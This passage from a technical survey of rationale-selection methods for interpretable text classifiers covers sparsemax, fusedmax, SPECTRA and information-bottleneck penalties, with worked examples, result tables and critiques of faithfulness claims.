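The top $k$ words then form $S$. Suppose the generator scores "ruby" at 1.0, "red-amber" at 0.8 and "and" at 0.1:

| $k$ | Word | Score | $1 + k\,s_{(k)}$ | Sum of the top $k$ scores | Condition holds |
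|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ruby | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 | red-amber | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 3 | and | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 | No |

Two words get nonzero weight. The threshold is $(1.8 - 1)/2 = 0.4$, so the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18.

Equivalently, a word stays if the amounts by which higher scores exceed its own add up to less than 1. The total is 0.2 for "red-amber", which stays, and $0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6$ for "and", which is dropped.

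### Which words receive a gradient

Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of word $i$. The derivative with respect to its score is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{loss}}{\partial s_i} = \begin{cases} g_i - \dfrac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} g_j & \text{if } i \in S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The word "and" was not kept, so it gets no gradient, however useful it might be. For the two kept words, the gradient of each score depends on how the word's $g$ compares with the average. If $g$ is −0.3 for "ruby" and −0.1 for "red-amber", more weight on either word would lower the loss. But the average is −0.2, so the gradients for the scores are −0.1 and +0.1, and training lowers the score of "red-amber" because it helps less than "ruby".

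A closed HardKuma gate can reopen at the next draw, but a word dropped by sparsemax can return only if the scores change, for instance because training on a different review updates the generator.

Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 makes the selection stricter. At a temperature of 0.1, the three scores become 10, 8 and 1, the threshold is 9, and all the weight goes to "ruby". Softmax at the same temperature still gives "red-amber" a weight of 0.12. Martins and Astudillo prove that sparsemax puts all the weight on the top word when its lead is at least the temperature. When only one word has weight, its $g_i$ equals the average, and the gradient is zero for every score in the text.

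Guerreiro and Martins trained their sparsemax models at temperatures of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. Any of these temperatures would leave only "ruby" in the example, so their generators have to give several words nearly equal scores to keep them all. One training pass through the beer reviews took 40 seconds, the same as with REINFORCE.

### Entmax and fusedmax

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, placed softmax and sparsemax in one family, called entmax, whose parameter $\alpha$ is 1 for softmax and 2 for sparsemax. The version halfway between them, 1.5-entmax, produces exact zeros like sparsemax but drops fewer words. In the example, it gives weights of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08.

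Neither method takes account of word order. Fusedmax, which Niculae and Blondel (2017) proposed in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, adds a cost for differences between neighbours:

$$\mathrm{fusedmax}(s) = \arg\min_{p \in \Delta} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p - s \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} |p_{t+1} - p_t|.$$

The cost is the same as in the contiguity penalty of Lei and colleagues, but here it shapes the mask directly instead of entering the training loss. Niculae and Blondel show that the solution takes two steps. The first smooths the scores, which pulls neighbours together and makes some of them equal, and the second applies sparsemax. With $\lambda = 0.3$, smoothing turns the scores of "ruby red-amber and" into 0.75, 0.75 and 0.4, and sparsemax then subtracts 0.3 from each:

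| $\lambda$ | ruby | red-amber | and |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparsemax) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A penalty meant to produce contiguous phrases can bring back a word that sparsemax had dropped, and at a value of 0.6 it makes the mask useless.

The gradient also vanishes when all the kept words form a single block with one shared weight, because a small change in any score then leaves every weight unchanged. This happens when fusedmax keeps the whole text and when it selects exactly one phrase, which is what it was designed to do.

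### Nothing sets the length

Because the weights add up to 1, sparsemax always keeps at least one word, so it can't produce the empty rationales that some HardKuma runs end with. But the usual sparsity penalty on the sum of the mask values has no effect, since that sum is 1 whether the model keeps two words or all 145. Penalizing the number of words with a positive weight doesn't help either, because that number changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient. The temperature influences the length only indirectly, because the generator can offset it by learning larger or smaller scores.

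The weights also shrink as the rationale grows. Three equally weighted words get 0.33 each, while 19 words, or 13% of an average beer review, get 0.053 each. The predictor receives the word vectors multiplied by these weights, so the vectors in a long rationale are scaled down much more than those in a short one. Setting all positive weights to 1 would prevent this but would bring back the jump at the threshold. Sparsemax still did well in Guerreiro and Martins' experiments, with a macro F1 of 0.82 on SST, compared with 0.80 for HardKuma.

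Guerreiro and Martins measured the average share of words kept in five runs per method, each with a different random seed. The ranges show the lowest and highest run:

| Dataset | Sparsemax | Fusedmax | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17% (13–23%) | 60% (14–100%) | 15% (12–19%) |
| AgNews | 13% (11–15%) | 32% (10–66%) | 19% (18–19%) |
| IMDB | 2% (2–3%) | 2% (1–2%) | 3% (2–3%) |
| BeerAdvocate | 11% (9–13%) | 26% (3–98%) | 8% (0–17%) |
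| Hotels | 3% (2–4%) | 4% (1–8%) | 9% (7–12%) |

Sparsemax selected a fairly consistent share of words between runs on the same dataset, even without a target share. The share differs widely between datasets, but the number of words differs less. It selected about three words on SST, four or five on AgNews, six on IMDB and 16 on BeerAdvocate. This fits its selection rule, which keeps many words only if their scores are almost identical. Users can't directly set the share they want, such as 10% of a film review.

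Fusedmax was erratic. One SST run kept every word, which makes it a full-text classifier, and one beer run kept 98%. Guerreiro and Martins attribute this to fusedmax's pull towards equal weights, which can make the model keep everything when the weights are already similar. They set $\lambda$ to 0.7, but they also divided the scores by a small temperature, so only words with close original scores are fused. Scores may well be close early in training, and because a fully fused text provides no gradient, a generator that starts with one could remain stuck.

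Rationale length also affects the match with human highlights. On Hotels, annotators marked about 10% of the text on average, while sparsemax kept 3%. Even if all the selected words were inside the highlights, recall would be about 30% and token F1 about 0.46. Sparsemax scored 0.17, so length explains only part of the poor match. On BeerAdvocate, where it kept 11% of the text, it scored 0.48. Fusedmax scored 0.25 on Hotels and 0.39 on BeerAdvocate.

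### When a zero weight hides a word

Papers use sparsemax in two places in a classifier, but it guarantees exclusion only when its weights are applied to the input words. Guerreiro and Martins do this with the mask $z = \mathrm{sparsemax}(\mathrm{gen}(x))$, which hides any word with a weight of zero from the predictor.

The classifiers in *The Explanation Game* apply the weights later. A bidirectional LSTM first processes the complete text and produces a hidden state $h_i$ at each word. Sparse attention then averages these states:

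$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i h_i,$$

and the output layer predicts the label from $c$. A weight of zero removes only the state at that position. As in the earlier "not good" example, the word can still affect the prediction through the states of its neighbours. The original sparsemax and fusedmax papers also used their methods on hidden states, as do newer attention layers based on entmax, such as those in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) and *EntmaxKV* (2026).

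The two uses are easy to confuse because both produce a short list of words. Even Guerreiro and Martins describe the earlier model with the formula for masked input. *The Explanation Game* calls its sparse explanations more faithful "by construction", which is true for the hidden states but not for the words.

The number of selected words varied here as well. Each share below is the average number of selected words divided by the average text length. Yelp contains reviews in five classes by star rating, and the SNLI figures are for the premise.

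| Dataset | Average length | Sparsemax | 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 2.6 words (14%) | 4.7 words (24%) |
| IMDB | 280 | 12.9 words (5%) | 28.2 words (10%) |
| AgNews, two topics | 38 | 4.1 words (11%) | 5.7 words (15%) |
| Yelp | 130 | 23.9 words (18%) | 60.6 words (47%) |
| SNLI | 14 | 8.3 words (59%) | 13.0 words (93%) |

On SNLI, 1.5-entmax left out only one word of an average premise, which is hardly a selection.

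*The Explanation Game* tested the selected words by passing them, without their order, to a simple linear classifier trained to predict the original classifier's decision. On IMDB, its predictions were correct 93.2% of the time when it used the words that sparsemax selected. When it used ten random words to predict the decisions of a softmax version, which classified reviews about as accurately, they were correct 67.3% of the time. The selected words are therefore informative about the decision, but the test doesn't establish that the original classifier relied on those words alone, because the linear classifier is a separate model.

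In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how widely the influence on each hidden state is spread over the input words, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). For bidirectional LSTMs with sparsemax, the average was 0.72 on IMDB and 0.91 on SST, almost the same as with softmax. A positive weight on one hidden state can therefore bring in information from much of the text.

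They also compared the attention weights with gradient-based estimates of importance. On IMDB, the rank correlation was 0.98 for hidden states but only 0.31 for input words. The correlation for hidden states is high almost by design, since a state with zero weight drops out of the average. The low correlation for input words means that the weights are a poor guide to which words influenced the prediction, although gradients are an imperfect measure of influence too.

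Meister and colleagues' further conclusion that making attention sparser spreads importance over more words is doubtful, because the correlations they report for it have the opposite sign. Their finding that hidden states mix many words doesn't depend on this conclusion.

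## Selectors with a hard word budget

Sparsemax has exact gradients but doesn't control length, while the top-$k$ rule sets a length only after training. SPECTRA, which Guerreiro and Martins proposed in 2021, has exact gradients and lets the user set a word budget, such as 10% of the words, that applies in both training and use.

### Finding the best mask

The generator gives each word a score $s_t$, which can be negative. The score of a whole mask adds up the scores of its words, plus a bonus $r \ge 0$ for every pair of neighbours that it keeps:

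$$\mathrm{score}(z) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t z_t + r \sum_{t=1}^{n-1} z_t z_{t+1}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t \le B.$$

Suppose the four words "ruby red-amber and clear" have scores of 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6, the budget is two words, and selecting adjacent words adds a bonus of 0.3. Without the bonus, the selector would pick "ruby" and "clear", which total 1.5. With it, the selector picks "ruby red-amber", which scores $0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.6$.

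Comparing all masks is impossible for a real review, but a dynamic program finds the best one in a single pass. At each word, and for each number $b$ of words used so far, it stores two totals. One is the best total for masks that drop the current word ("off"), and the other is the best for masks that keep it ("on"):

$$\mathrm{off}(t, b) = \max\big(\mathrm{off}(t-1, b),\ \mathrm{on}(t-1, b)\big),$$
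$$\mathrm{on}(t, b) = s_t + \max\big(\mathrm{off}(t-1, b-1),\ \mathrm{on}(t-1, b-1) + r\big).$$

For the four words this gives the following totals, with a dash where no such mask exists:

| Word | Off, 0 used | Off, 1 used | Off, 2 used | On, 1 used | On, 2 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruby | 0 | – | – | 0.9 | – |
| red-amber | 0 | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| and | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
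| clear | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The highest total in the last row is 1.6. It traces back to the row for "red-amber", where the program had kept both of the first two words.

The running time is proportional to the length of the text times the budget. A 145-word beer review with a budget of 15 words needs about 4,500 table entries. Since the budget is a share of the text, doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

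Guerreiro and Martins set the budget to 10% of the text for BeerAdvocate, 15% for Hotels and 20% for SST, AgNews and IMDB. Their bonus was 0.001 or 0.005, so it changes the selection only when competing masks have very similar scores. The budget is only an upper limit. It prevents the generator from selecting the full text, but a generator that gives every word a clearly negative score still selects nothing.

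### Making the selection differentiable

Like any hard choice, the best mask gives the generator no useful gradient. Niculae, Martins and colleagues (2018), in *SparseMAP*, solved this problem by allowing weighted mixtures of masks and subtracting a quadratic term:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z}\ \frac{\mathrm{score}(z)}{T} - \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2.$$

The search now covers all mixtures of masks that respect the budget. A word's value in $\hat{z}$ is the total weight of the masks that keep it, and the neighbour bonus is proportional to the total weight of the masks that keep both words. The temperature $T$ divides the scores, as in sparsemax. The quadratic penalty is 0.5 for one word at full value but only 0.25 in total for two words at half value. Masks with similar scores therefore share the weight, while masks with much lower scores get exactly zero.

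The solver, called the active set method, needs only repeated runs of the dynamic program. At $T = 0.2$, the four scores become 4.5, 2, −0.5 and 3, and the bonus becomes 1.5. The method then takes these steps:

1. The dynamic program finds "ruby red-amber", which starts with all the weight.
2. The method subtracts each word's current mask value from its score, which leaves 3.5, 1, −0.5 and 3. With these scores "ruby … clear" reaches 6.5 and "ruby red-amber" only 6.0, so "ruby … clear" joins the mixture.
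3. The best weights for the two masks are 0.75 and 0.25. After a new subtraction both masks score 6.25 and no other mask scores higher, so the method stops.

*Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) explains that the method drops a mask if its weight turns negative along the way. The final mask values are 1 for "ruby", 0.75 for "red-amber", 0 for "and" and 0.25 for "clear". They add up to the budget of two, but three words have a positive value, so during training the predictor can receive parts of more words than the budget allows.

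In this example, the weight of "ruby red-amber" follows a simple formula as long as the same two masks share the weight:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s_{\text{red-amber}} + r - s_{\text{clear}}}{2T}.$$

Raising the score of "red-amber" by 0.01 now raises its mask value by 0.025 and lowers that of "clear" by the same amount. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to a word's mask value, the gradient for the score is

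$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{loss}}{\partial s_{\text{red-amber}}} = \frac{g_{\text{red-amber}} - g_{\text{clear}}}{2T},$$

and the gradient for "clear" is the same with the opposite sign. "Ruby" gets no gradient because both masks keep it, and "and" gets none because neither does. Niculae and colleagues prove that the gradient in general depends only on the masks in the mixture. Computing it is cheap because the solver has already produced the necessary quantities. As with sparsemax, the gradient is zero for every word when a single mask has all the weight.

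Lowering the temperature produces that situation. In the example, the weight of "ruby red-amber" is 0.75 at $T = 0.2$ and reaches 1 at $T = 0.1$. Guerreiro and Martins trained SPECTRA at the same temperatures as sparsemax and switched to 0.001 for validation and testing. At 0.001, the two masks would share the weight only if their scores differed by less than 0.001. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same effect: when a model is very confident, the mixture is the same as the single best structure. The user therefore nearly always gets a yes-or-no mask within the budget. However, as with rounded Gumbel-Softmax gates, training and use no longer match, because "clear" was partly visible in training and is hidden in use.

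Without the neighbour bonus, the solution has a closed form similar to that of sparsemax:

$$\hat{z}_t = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ s_t/T - \tau)\big).$$

The threshold $\tau$ is 0 if the values already fit the budget, and otherwise just large enough to bring their sum down to $B$. Fifteen selected words can each have a value of 1, so the word vectors don't shrink as the rationale grows, unlike with sparsemax.

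SPECTRA's selection layer is LP-SparseMAP (Niculae and Martins, 2020), which generalises SparseMAP to problems with several overlapping constraints and no fast search that covers them all. It solves a small SparseMAP problem for each constraint, averages the values where constraints overlap, adjusts the scores to reduce disagreement, and repeats. For highlights, the dynamic program already handles the bonus and the budget together, so one round is enough and the result is ordinary SparseMAP.

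### Agreement with human highlights and training time

Guerreiro and Martins compared the selected words with human highlights on the two datasets that have them. The scores are averages of token F1 over five runs:

| Method | BeerAdvocate | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| HardKuma | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Sparsemax | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, contiguous rule | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| REINFORCE, contiguous rule | 0.35 | 0.14 |

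SPECTRA leads HardKuma on beer reviews, but HardKuma's runs ranged from 0 to 0.90, so the lead is weak evidence of how HardKuma compares at its best. HardKuma's advantage on Hotels is more solid because its worst run matched SPECTRA's average. The budget can't explain SPECTRA's low score on Hotels. Highlights make up about 10% of the text, so a 15% selection that covered them fully would have a token F1 of 0.80. SPECTRA must have picked many words outside the highlights.

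On beer reviews, the selector usually skipped function words such as "the" inside sentences annotators marked in full. This lowers token F1 without making the rationale less informative. It also suggests that the neighbour bonus was too small to fill such gaps.

The repeated searches make training slower:

| Seconds per training pass | SST | AgNews | IMDB | BeerAdvocate | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
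| SPECTRA | 20 | 300 | 600 | 85 | 550 |
| HardKuma | 18 | 180 | 120 | 75 | 220 |
| Sparsemax | 15 | 165 | 120 | 40 | 200 |

The slowdown is worst on IMDB, where an average review of 280 words has a budget of 56. But SPECTRA also took much longer on the short AgNews items, so length isn't the only factor. The number of times the solver reruns the dynamic program probably matters too. In return, SPECTRA has no multiplier to tune.

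### Aligning the words of two sentences

The same layer can select links between the words of two sentences. Guerreiro and Martins tested this on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar dataset whose premises are about 50% longer. The generator encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately and scores each pair of words by the dot product of their vectors. Each link joins one premise word and one hypothesis word, so the constraints on the two sentences overlap. With at most one link per word, a ten-word premise and an eight-word hypothesis have 18 constraints. LP-SparseMAP ran for up to 10 rounds per example in training and up to 1,000 at inference.

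Guerreiro and Martins tried two kinds of predictor. One receives every premise word's vector along with the linked words. The other, which they call faithful, receives information about the premise only through the links. The scores are macro F1:

| Constraint | SNLI | MNLI | SNLI, links only | MNLI, links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one link per premise word | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
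| At most one link per word | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| At most one per word, and 4 (SNLI) or 6 (MNLI) in total | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

ESIM, the standard model theirs is based on, scored 0.86 on SNLI and 0.74 on MNLI. Four links are enough to get within 4 points of ESIM on SNLI, even when the predictor has no other access to the premise. One training pass took about an hour with the constraints and less than half an hour for ESIM.

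"Faithful" is too strong a word here because the linked vectors come from a bidirectional LSTM that has already processed the whole premise. As with sparse attention, the guarantee applies to hidden states, not words.

A further experiment shows how little an alignment can reveal about the prediction. HANS is a test set for detecting models that assume a premise supports any hypothesis built from the same words. After training on MNLI alone, the model with at most one link per word was right on about 1% or fewer of the pairs where the premise doesn't support the hypothesis. Guerreiro and Martins then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, and the model got practically all of these pairs right, but the alignments they inspected looked much the same as before. The improvement came from how the predictor used the links, which the user can't see.

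### Rewriting the selected words

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023) used SPECTRA in *CREST* to produce counterfactuals, which are edited versions of a text with a different label. They first train SPECTRA on the classification task and blank out the words it selects. A version of the language model T5 then fills the gaps. T5 learns this from original texts with their true labels in front, and it receives the opposite label when creating a counterfactual. For a beer review, this could turn "a very pleasant ruby color" into a complaint and leave the rest of the review unchanged.

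They compared CREST with MiCE, which chooses the words to replace from the gradients of an ordinary classifier. A separate classifier judged whether the new IMDB reviews had the intended label. The edit distance is 0 for an unchanged text and grows with the amount of rewriting:

| Method | Intended label | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, 30% of words masked | 75.8% | 0.33 |
| MiCE, 30% of words masked | 76.8% | 0.39 |
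| CREST, 50% of words masked | 93.2% | 0.66 |
| MiCE, 50% of words masked | 83.2% | 0.65 |
| Edits by people | 93.4% | 0.14 |

This also tests the rationales, since replacing the selected words should change the label if those words carry it. At 30%, replacing SPECTRA's words changed the label about as often as replacing the gradient-based choice, and at 50% it did so clearly more often. But people matched the success rate of CREST's best version with far smaller changes, so the label depends on much less than half of a review. On SNLI, MiCE changed the label more often than CREST at both settings, though with larger edits. In a small human study, two annotators per dataset rated CREST's texts as more valid and natural than MiCE's, but less so than the human edits.

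Treviso and colleagues also used the counterfactuals to train a new rationale selector. It processes the original and the edited text, and an extra loss term penalises differences between the two masks. They expect the passage that makes a review positive to be in the same place as the passage that makes its edited version negative. They report that this training made the rationales more plausible and the classifier more robust.

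### Reading a pooled vector

Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks*, changed what the predictor receives. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that retrieves the stored patterns most similar to a query. Here the stored patterns are the vectors of the words in a text, and the query is a learned vector. SparseMAP selects exactly $k$ words instead of at most $k$, which rules out an empty rationale. The layer then adds up the selected vectors,

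$$q = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat{z}_t\, v_t,$$

and the predictor computes the label from this single pooled vector $q$. In SPECTRA, by contrast, it processes the masked text word by word.

On beer reviews, the version with a neighbour bonus had a token F1 of 0.63, close to SPECTRA's 0.61. Without the bonus, which was only 0.001, the score was 0.42. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the ranges over five runs overlap (0.49–0.70 with the bonus and 0.29–0.62 without). Santos and colleagues say their models predict as well as or slightly better than earlier ones on all datasets, but on beer reviews the version with the bonus had a higher squared error than SPECTRA (0.020 against 0.017).

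The exclusion guarantee holds if each vector $v_t$ represents a single word without its context, because a word with a value of zero then can't affect $q$. In that case, the sum would also remove the visible gaps between selected words, but it would lose their order. If the vectors come from an encoder that has processed the full text, the guarantee fails, as with sparse attention.

The 2024 papers are not entirely clear on this. Both describe pooling word embeddings, but the extended version, *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024), gives the layer 200 dimensions to match the encoder's vectors. SPECTRA's word embeddings have 300 dimensions, while its bidirectional LSTM encoders have a hidden size of 200. This suggests that the layer pools vectors that already contain context, in which case the model lacks the guarantee.

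## Limiting the rationale with an information bottleneck

The penalties and budgets described so far count selected words. Paranjape and colleagues started instead from the amount of information a rationale carries about its text. They derived a penalty that pulls each sentence's probability of selection towards a value the user sets.

### Mutual information and KL divergence

The mutual information between a rationale and a label is how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label. If positive and negative beer reviews are equally common, that uncertainty starts at $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If every rationale makes one of the two labels 90% likely, 0.325 nats remain, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats.

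The mutual information between a rationale and the full text measures how much the rationale reveals about the text it came from. A short rationale can carry more information than a longer one. For example, "smells of burnt marmalade" could come from very few reviews, while "I liked this beer a lot overall" could come from thousands.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

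$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{r(i)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A coin that always lands heads has a divergence of 0.69 nats from a fair coin. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

### The bottleneck objective and its bound

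Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal without losing what matters in it. A transcript of a speech has far lower entropy than the recording but preserves the words. To define what matters, they used a second variable $Y$, such as the words or a label, and looked for a compressed version $Z$ of the signal $X$ that minimises

$$I(X; Z) - \beta\, I(Z; Y).$$

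At $\beta = 0$ the best solution maps every signal to the same point, and a very large $\beta$ preserves ever finer detail.

Computing $I(X;Z)$ is usually infeasible because it depends on $p(z)$, the distribution of $Z$ over all possible inputs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced $p(z)$ with a distribution $r(z)$ of their own choice, called the prior. This gives an upper bound:

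$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, r(z))\big] - \mathrm{KL}(p(z) \,\|\, r(z)) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, r(z))\big].$$

The inequality holds because the subtracted divergence is never negative. The closer the prior is to the true $p(z)$, the tighter the bound.

A second bound covers the label. If $q(y \mid z)$ is the predictor's probability for label $y$, then $I(Z;Y)$ is at least $H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid z)]$. The data fix $H(Y)$, so training can ignore it and minimise

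$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, r(z)).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The weight $\beta$ now multiplies the compression term, so a large $\beta$ means strong compression, the opposite of its effect in the 1999 formula. Paranjape and colleagues use $\beta$ in both formulas.

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, using a list of 256 random numbers as $Z$. The error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best values of $\beta$ were between 0.001 and 0.01. Above that range, the error rose steeply because $Z$ could no longer carry enough information to distinguish ten digits.

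### A prior on the share of sentences

A list of 256 numbers is no use as a rationale. Paranjape and colleagues therefore define $Z$ as the masked text, $z = m \odot x$, with one mask value $m_j$ per sentence. The generator keeps sentence $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others given the text, and the prior keeps every sentence with the same fixed probability $\pi$. Their loss is

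$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\big] + \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi),$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi) = p_j \log \frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1 - p_j) \log \frac{1 - p_j}{1 - \pi}.$$

Gumbel-Softmax gates make the sampled masks differentiable, and computing the penalty's exact gradient requires no sampling. If annotators mark 10% of a typical text, the user can set $\pi = 0.1$.

With $\pi = 0.2$, a sentence with a keep-probability of 0.9 adds $0.9 \log 4.5 + 0.1 \log 0.125 = 1.15$ nats. Other values give:

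| Keep-probability | KL penalty in nats | Expected number of selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1 |

The KL penalty rises on both sides of 0.2, so it also discourages the generator from keeping too little, whereas a penalty on the number of selected sentences is lowest when the generator keeps nothing.

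But the penalty applies to each sentence's probability and not to the length of the rationale. In a text of ten sentences, a generator that has made up its mind pays more than one that guesses:

| Selection from ten sentences | Expected length | Total KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence with probability 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| No sentence, with certainty | 0 | 2.23 |
| Two particular sentences, with certainty | 2 | 5.00 |
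| All ten sentences, with certainty | 10 | 16.09 |

A generator that is certain to keep exactly the target number of sentences gets more than twice the KL penalty of one that is certain to keep none. Each sentence it is certain to keep adds $\log 5$ to the penalty, and each one it is certain to drop adds $\log 1.25$. The difference is $\log 4 = 1.39$, so when the generator is certain about every sentence, the KL penalty is a constant plus an ordinary count penalty of 1.39 per kept sentence.

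Prediction error can push the generator away from guessing, but only so far. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which keeping a sentence lowers the cross-entropy. The best keep-probability then satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose one sentence determines a two-class label, and without it the predictor gives each class a probability of 50%. Then $\Delta = \log 2$, and with $\pi = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$ the odds of keeping the sentence double from 0.25 to 0.5, so the generator keeps it only a third of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the generator would keep it 99.6% of the time.

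Paranjape and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and report that the results were not very sensitive to it. This may be because the model keeps the top-ranked share $\pi$ of sentences at test time, so it can select a sentence with a probability of one third if all the others are lower. The actual weight is somewhat uncertain, since their table of settings also lists an undefined "weight on SR" that ranges from 0.0001 on MultiRC to 0.5 on Movies.

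If the penalty is too strong, the generator can match the prior and give every sentence the same probability regardless of the text. This is known as posterior collapse. *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2020), which applies a similar bottleneck to individual words, tunes $\beta$ for this reason.

### The entropy term that the derivation drops

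The KL penalty on the mask is only part of what the bottleneck requires. A mask that always keeps everything doesn't depend on the text, but it lets the complete text through. Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on a small $\pi$ to prevent it. With $\pi = 0.9$, a generator that keeps a random 90% of each text incurs no penalty and compresses almost nothing.

The full derivation contains a second term that would have prevented this. For one sentence, the appendix of their paper arrives at

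$$\mathrm{KL}(p(z_j \mid x) \,\|\, r(z_j)) = \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi) - p_j \log p(x).$$

The second term penalizes the rationale for the content it reveals, and the penalty is larger when the text is improbable because $-\log p(x)$ is larger. If the keep-probability is uncorrelated with $-\log p(x)$, the term's average over texts is $\bar{p}_j H(X)$, where $\bar{p}_j$ is the average keep-probability and $H(X)$ is the entropy of the text. Paranjape and colleagues write this average as $\pi H(X)$ and drop it as a constant.

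That step assumes the average keep-probability already equals its target $\pi$, which is what the penalty is supposed to bring about. Until the generator meets that target, $\bar{p}_j H(X)$ rises with every additional sentence it keeps, so the dropped term penalizes length. The assumption of no correlation is also doubtful, because a generator may well keep distinctive sentences more often than stock phrases.

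But including the term would hardly have worked. If the entropy were 50 nats, raising the average keep-probability from 0.2 to 0.3 would add 5 nats to the loss. Predicting a balanced two-class label perfectly lowers the loss by at most 0.69 nats compared with guessing, so at $\beta = 1$ the best rationale would be almost empty.

The remaining penalty is best understood as a limit on how much the pattern of the mask reveals about the text. Its average is an upper bound on $I(M;X)$, the mutual information between mask and text. The penalty also discourages the mask from encoding the label, a benefit that isn't part of the bottleneck argument. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019), which presents an earlier method for images, points out that the mask alone can give away the class, for instance if it is empty for all images of one class. With the KL penalty and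 $\beta \ge 1$, such a code can't lower the total loss, because it lowers the cross-entropy by at most the information that the mask carries about the label and raises the penalty by at least that much.

An experiment confirms that the KL penalty alone does not shorten the rationale when $\pi$ is learnable, because the generator and the prior can both move to 1, where the divergence is zero. In what appears to be this version, the model kept 98% of the text on Movies and 96% on FEVER. Penalizing the number of sentences above $\pi$ also failed, with 99% and 98% kept. When Paranjape and colleagues put $\pi H(X)$ back into the loss, the shares fell to 45% and 14%, close to the 40% and 10% they had chosen by tuning. However, they had to set $H(X)$ by hand, so the user again has to find a suitable penalty weight.

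### Selection rates

With a fixed $\pi$, Paranjape and colleagues compared their penalty with a count penalty that applies only above $\pi$, like the one Jain and colleagues used. They drew masks from the trained generators and measured the average share of sentences kept:

| Dataset | Target $\pi$ | Count penalty above $\pi$ | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
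| Movies | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. In Evidence Inference, the model reads a report of a medical trial and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome.

The KL penalty comes within 0.02 of the target on four datasets, while the count penalty falls far short on three of them. On FEVER, however, the KL penalty keeps twice the intended share and the count penalty comes closer, which contradicts the paper's claim that the KL penalty consistently reaches the target. Reaching the target on average is also weak evidence that a generator selects the right sentences, since one that gives every sentence a probability of $\pi$ reaches it exactly.

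Paranjape and colleagues argue that their generator adapts the rationale's length to each text, because its selection rates vary more than they do with the count penalty. Some of this variation is chance. On FEVER, ten independent draws at a rate of 0.21 would give a variance of 0.017, and the measured variance is 0.03. On BoolQ, 25 draws at a rate of 0.22 would give a variance of 0.007, and the measured variance is 0.04, so adaptation is more plausible there. The variance of 1.70 listed for MultiRC must be an error or in a different unit, because the variance of a proportion can't exceed 0.25.

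For the scores that follow, the model always selected the top share $\pi$ of the sentences, which removes any adaptation in length. The rates above therefore do not describe the rationales behind these scores.

### Agreement with human highlights

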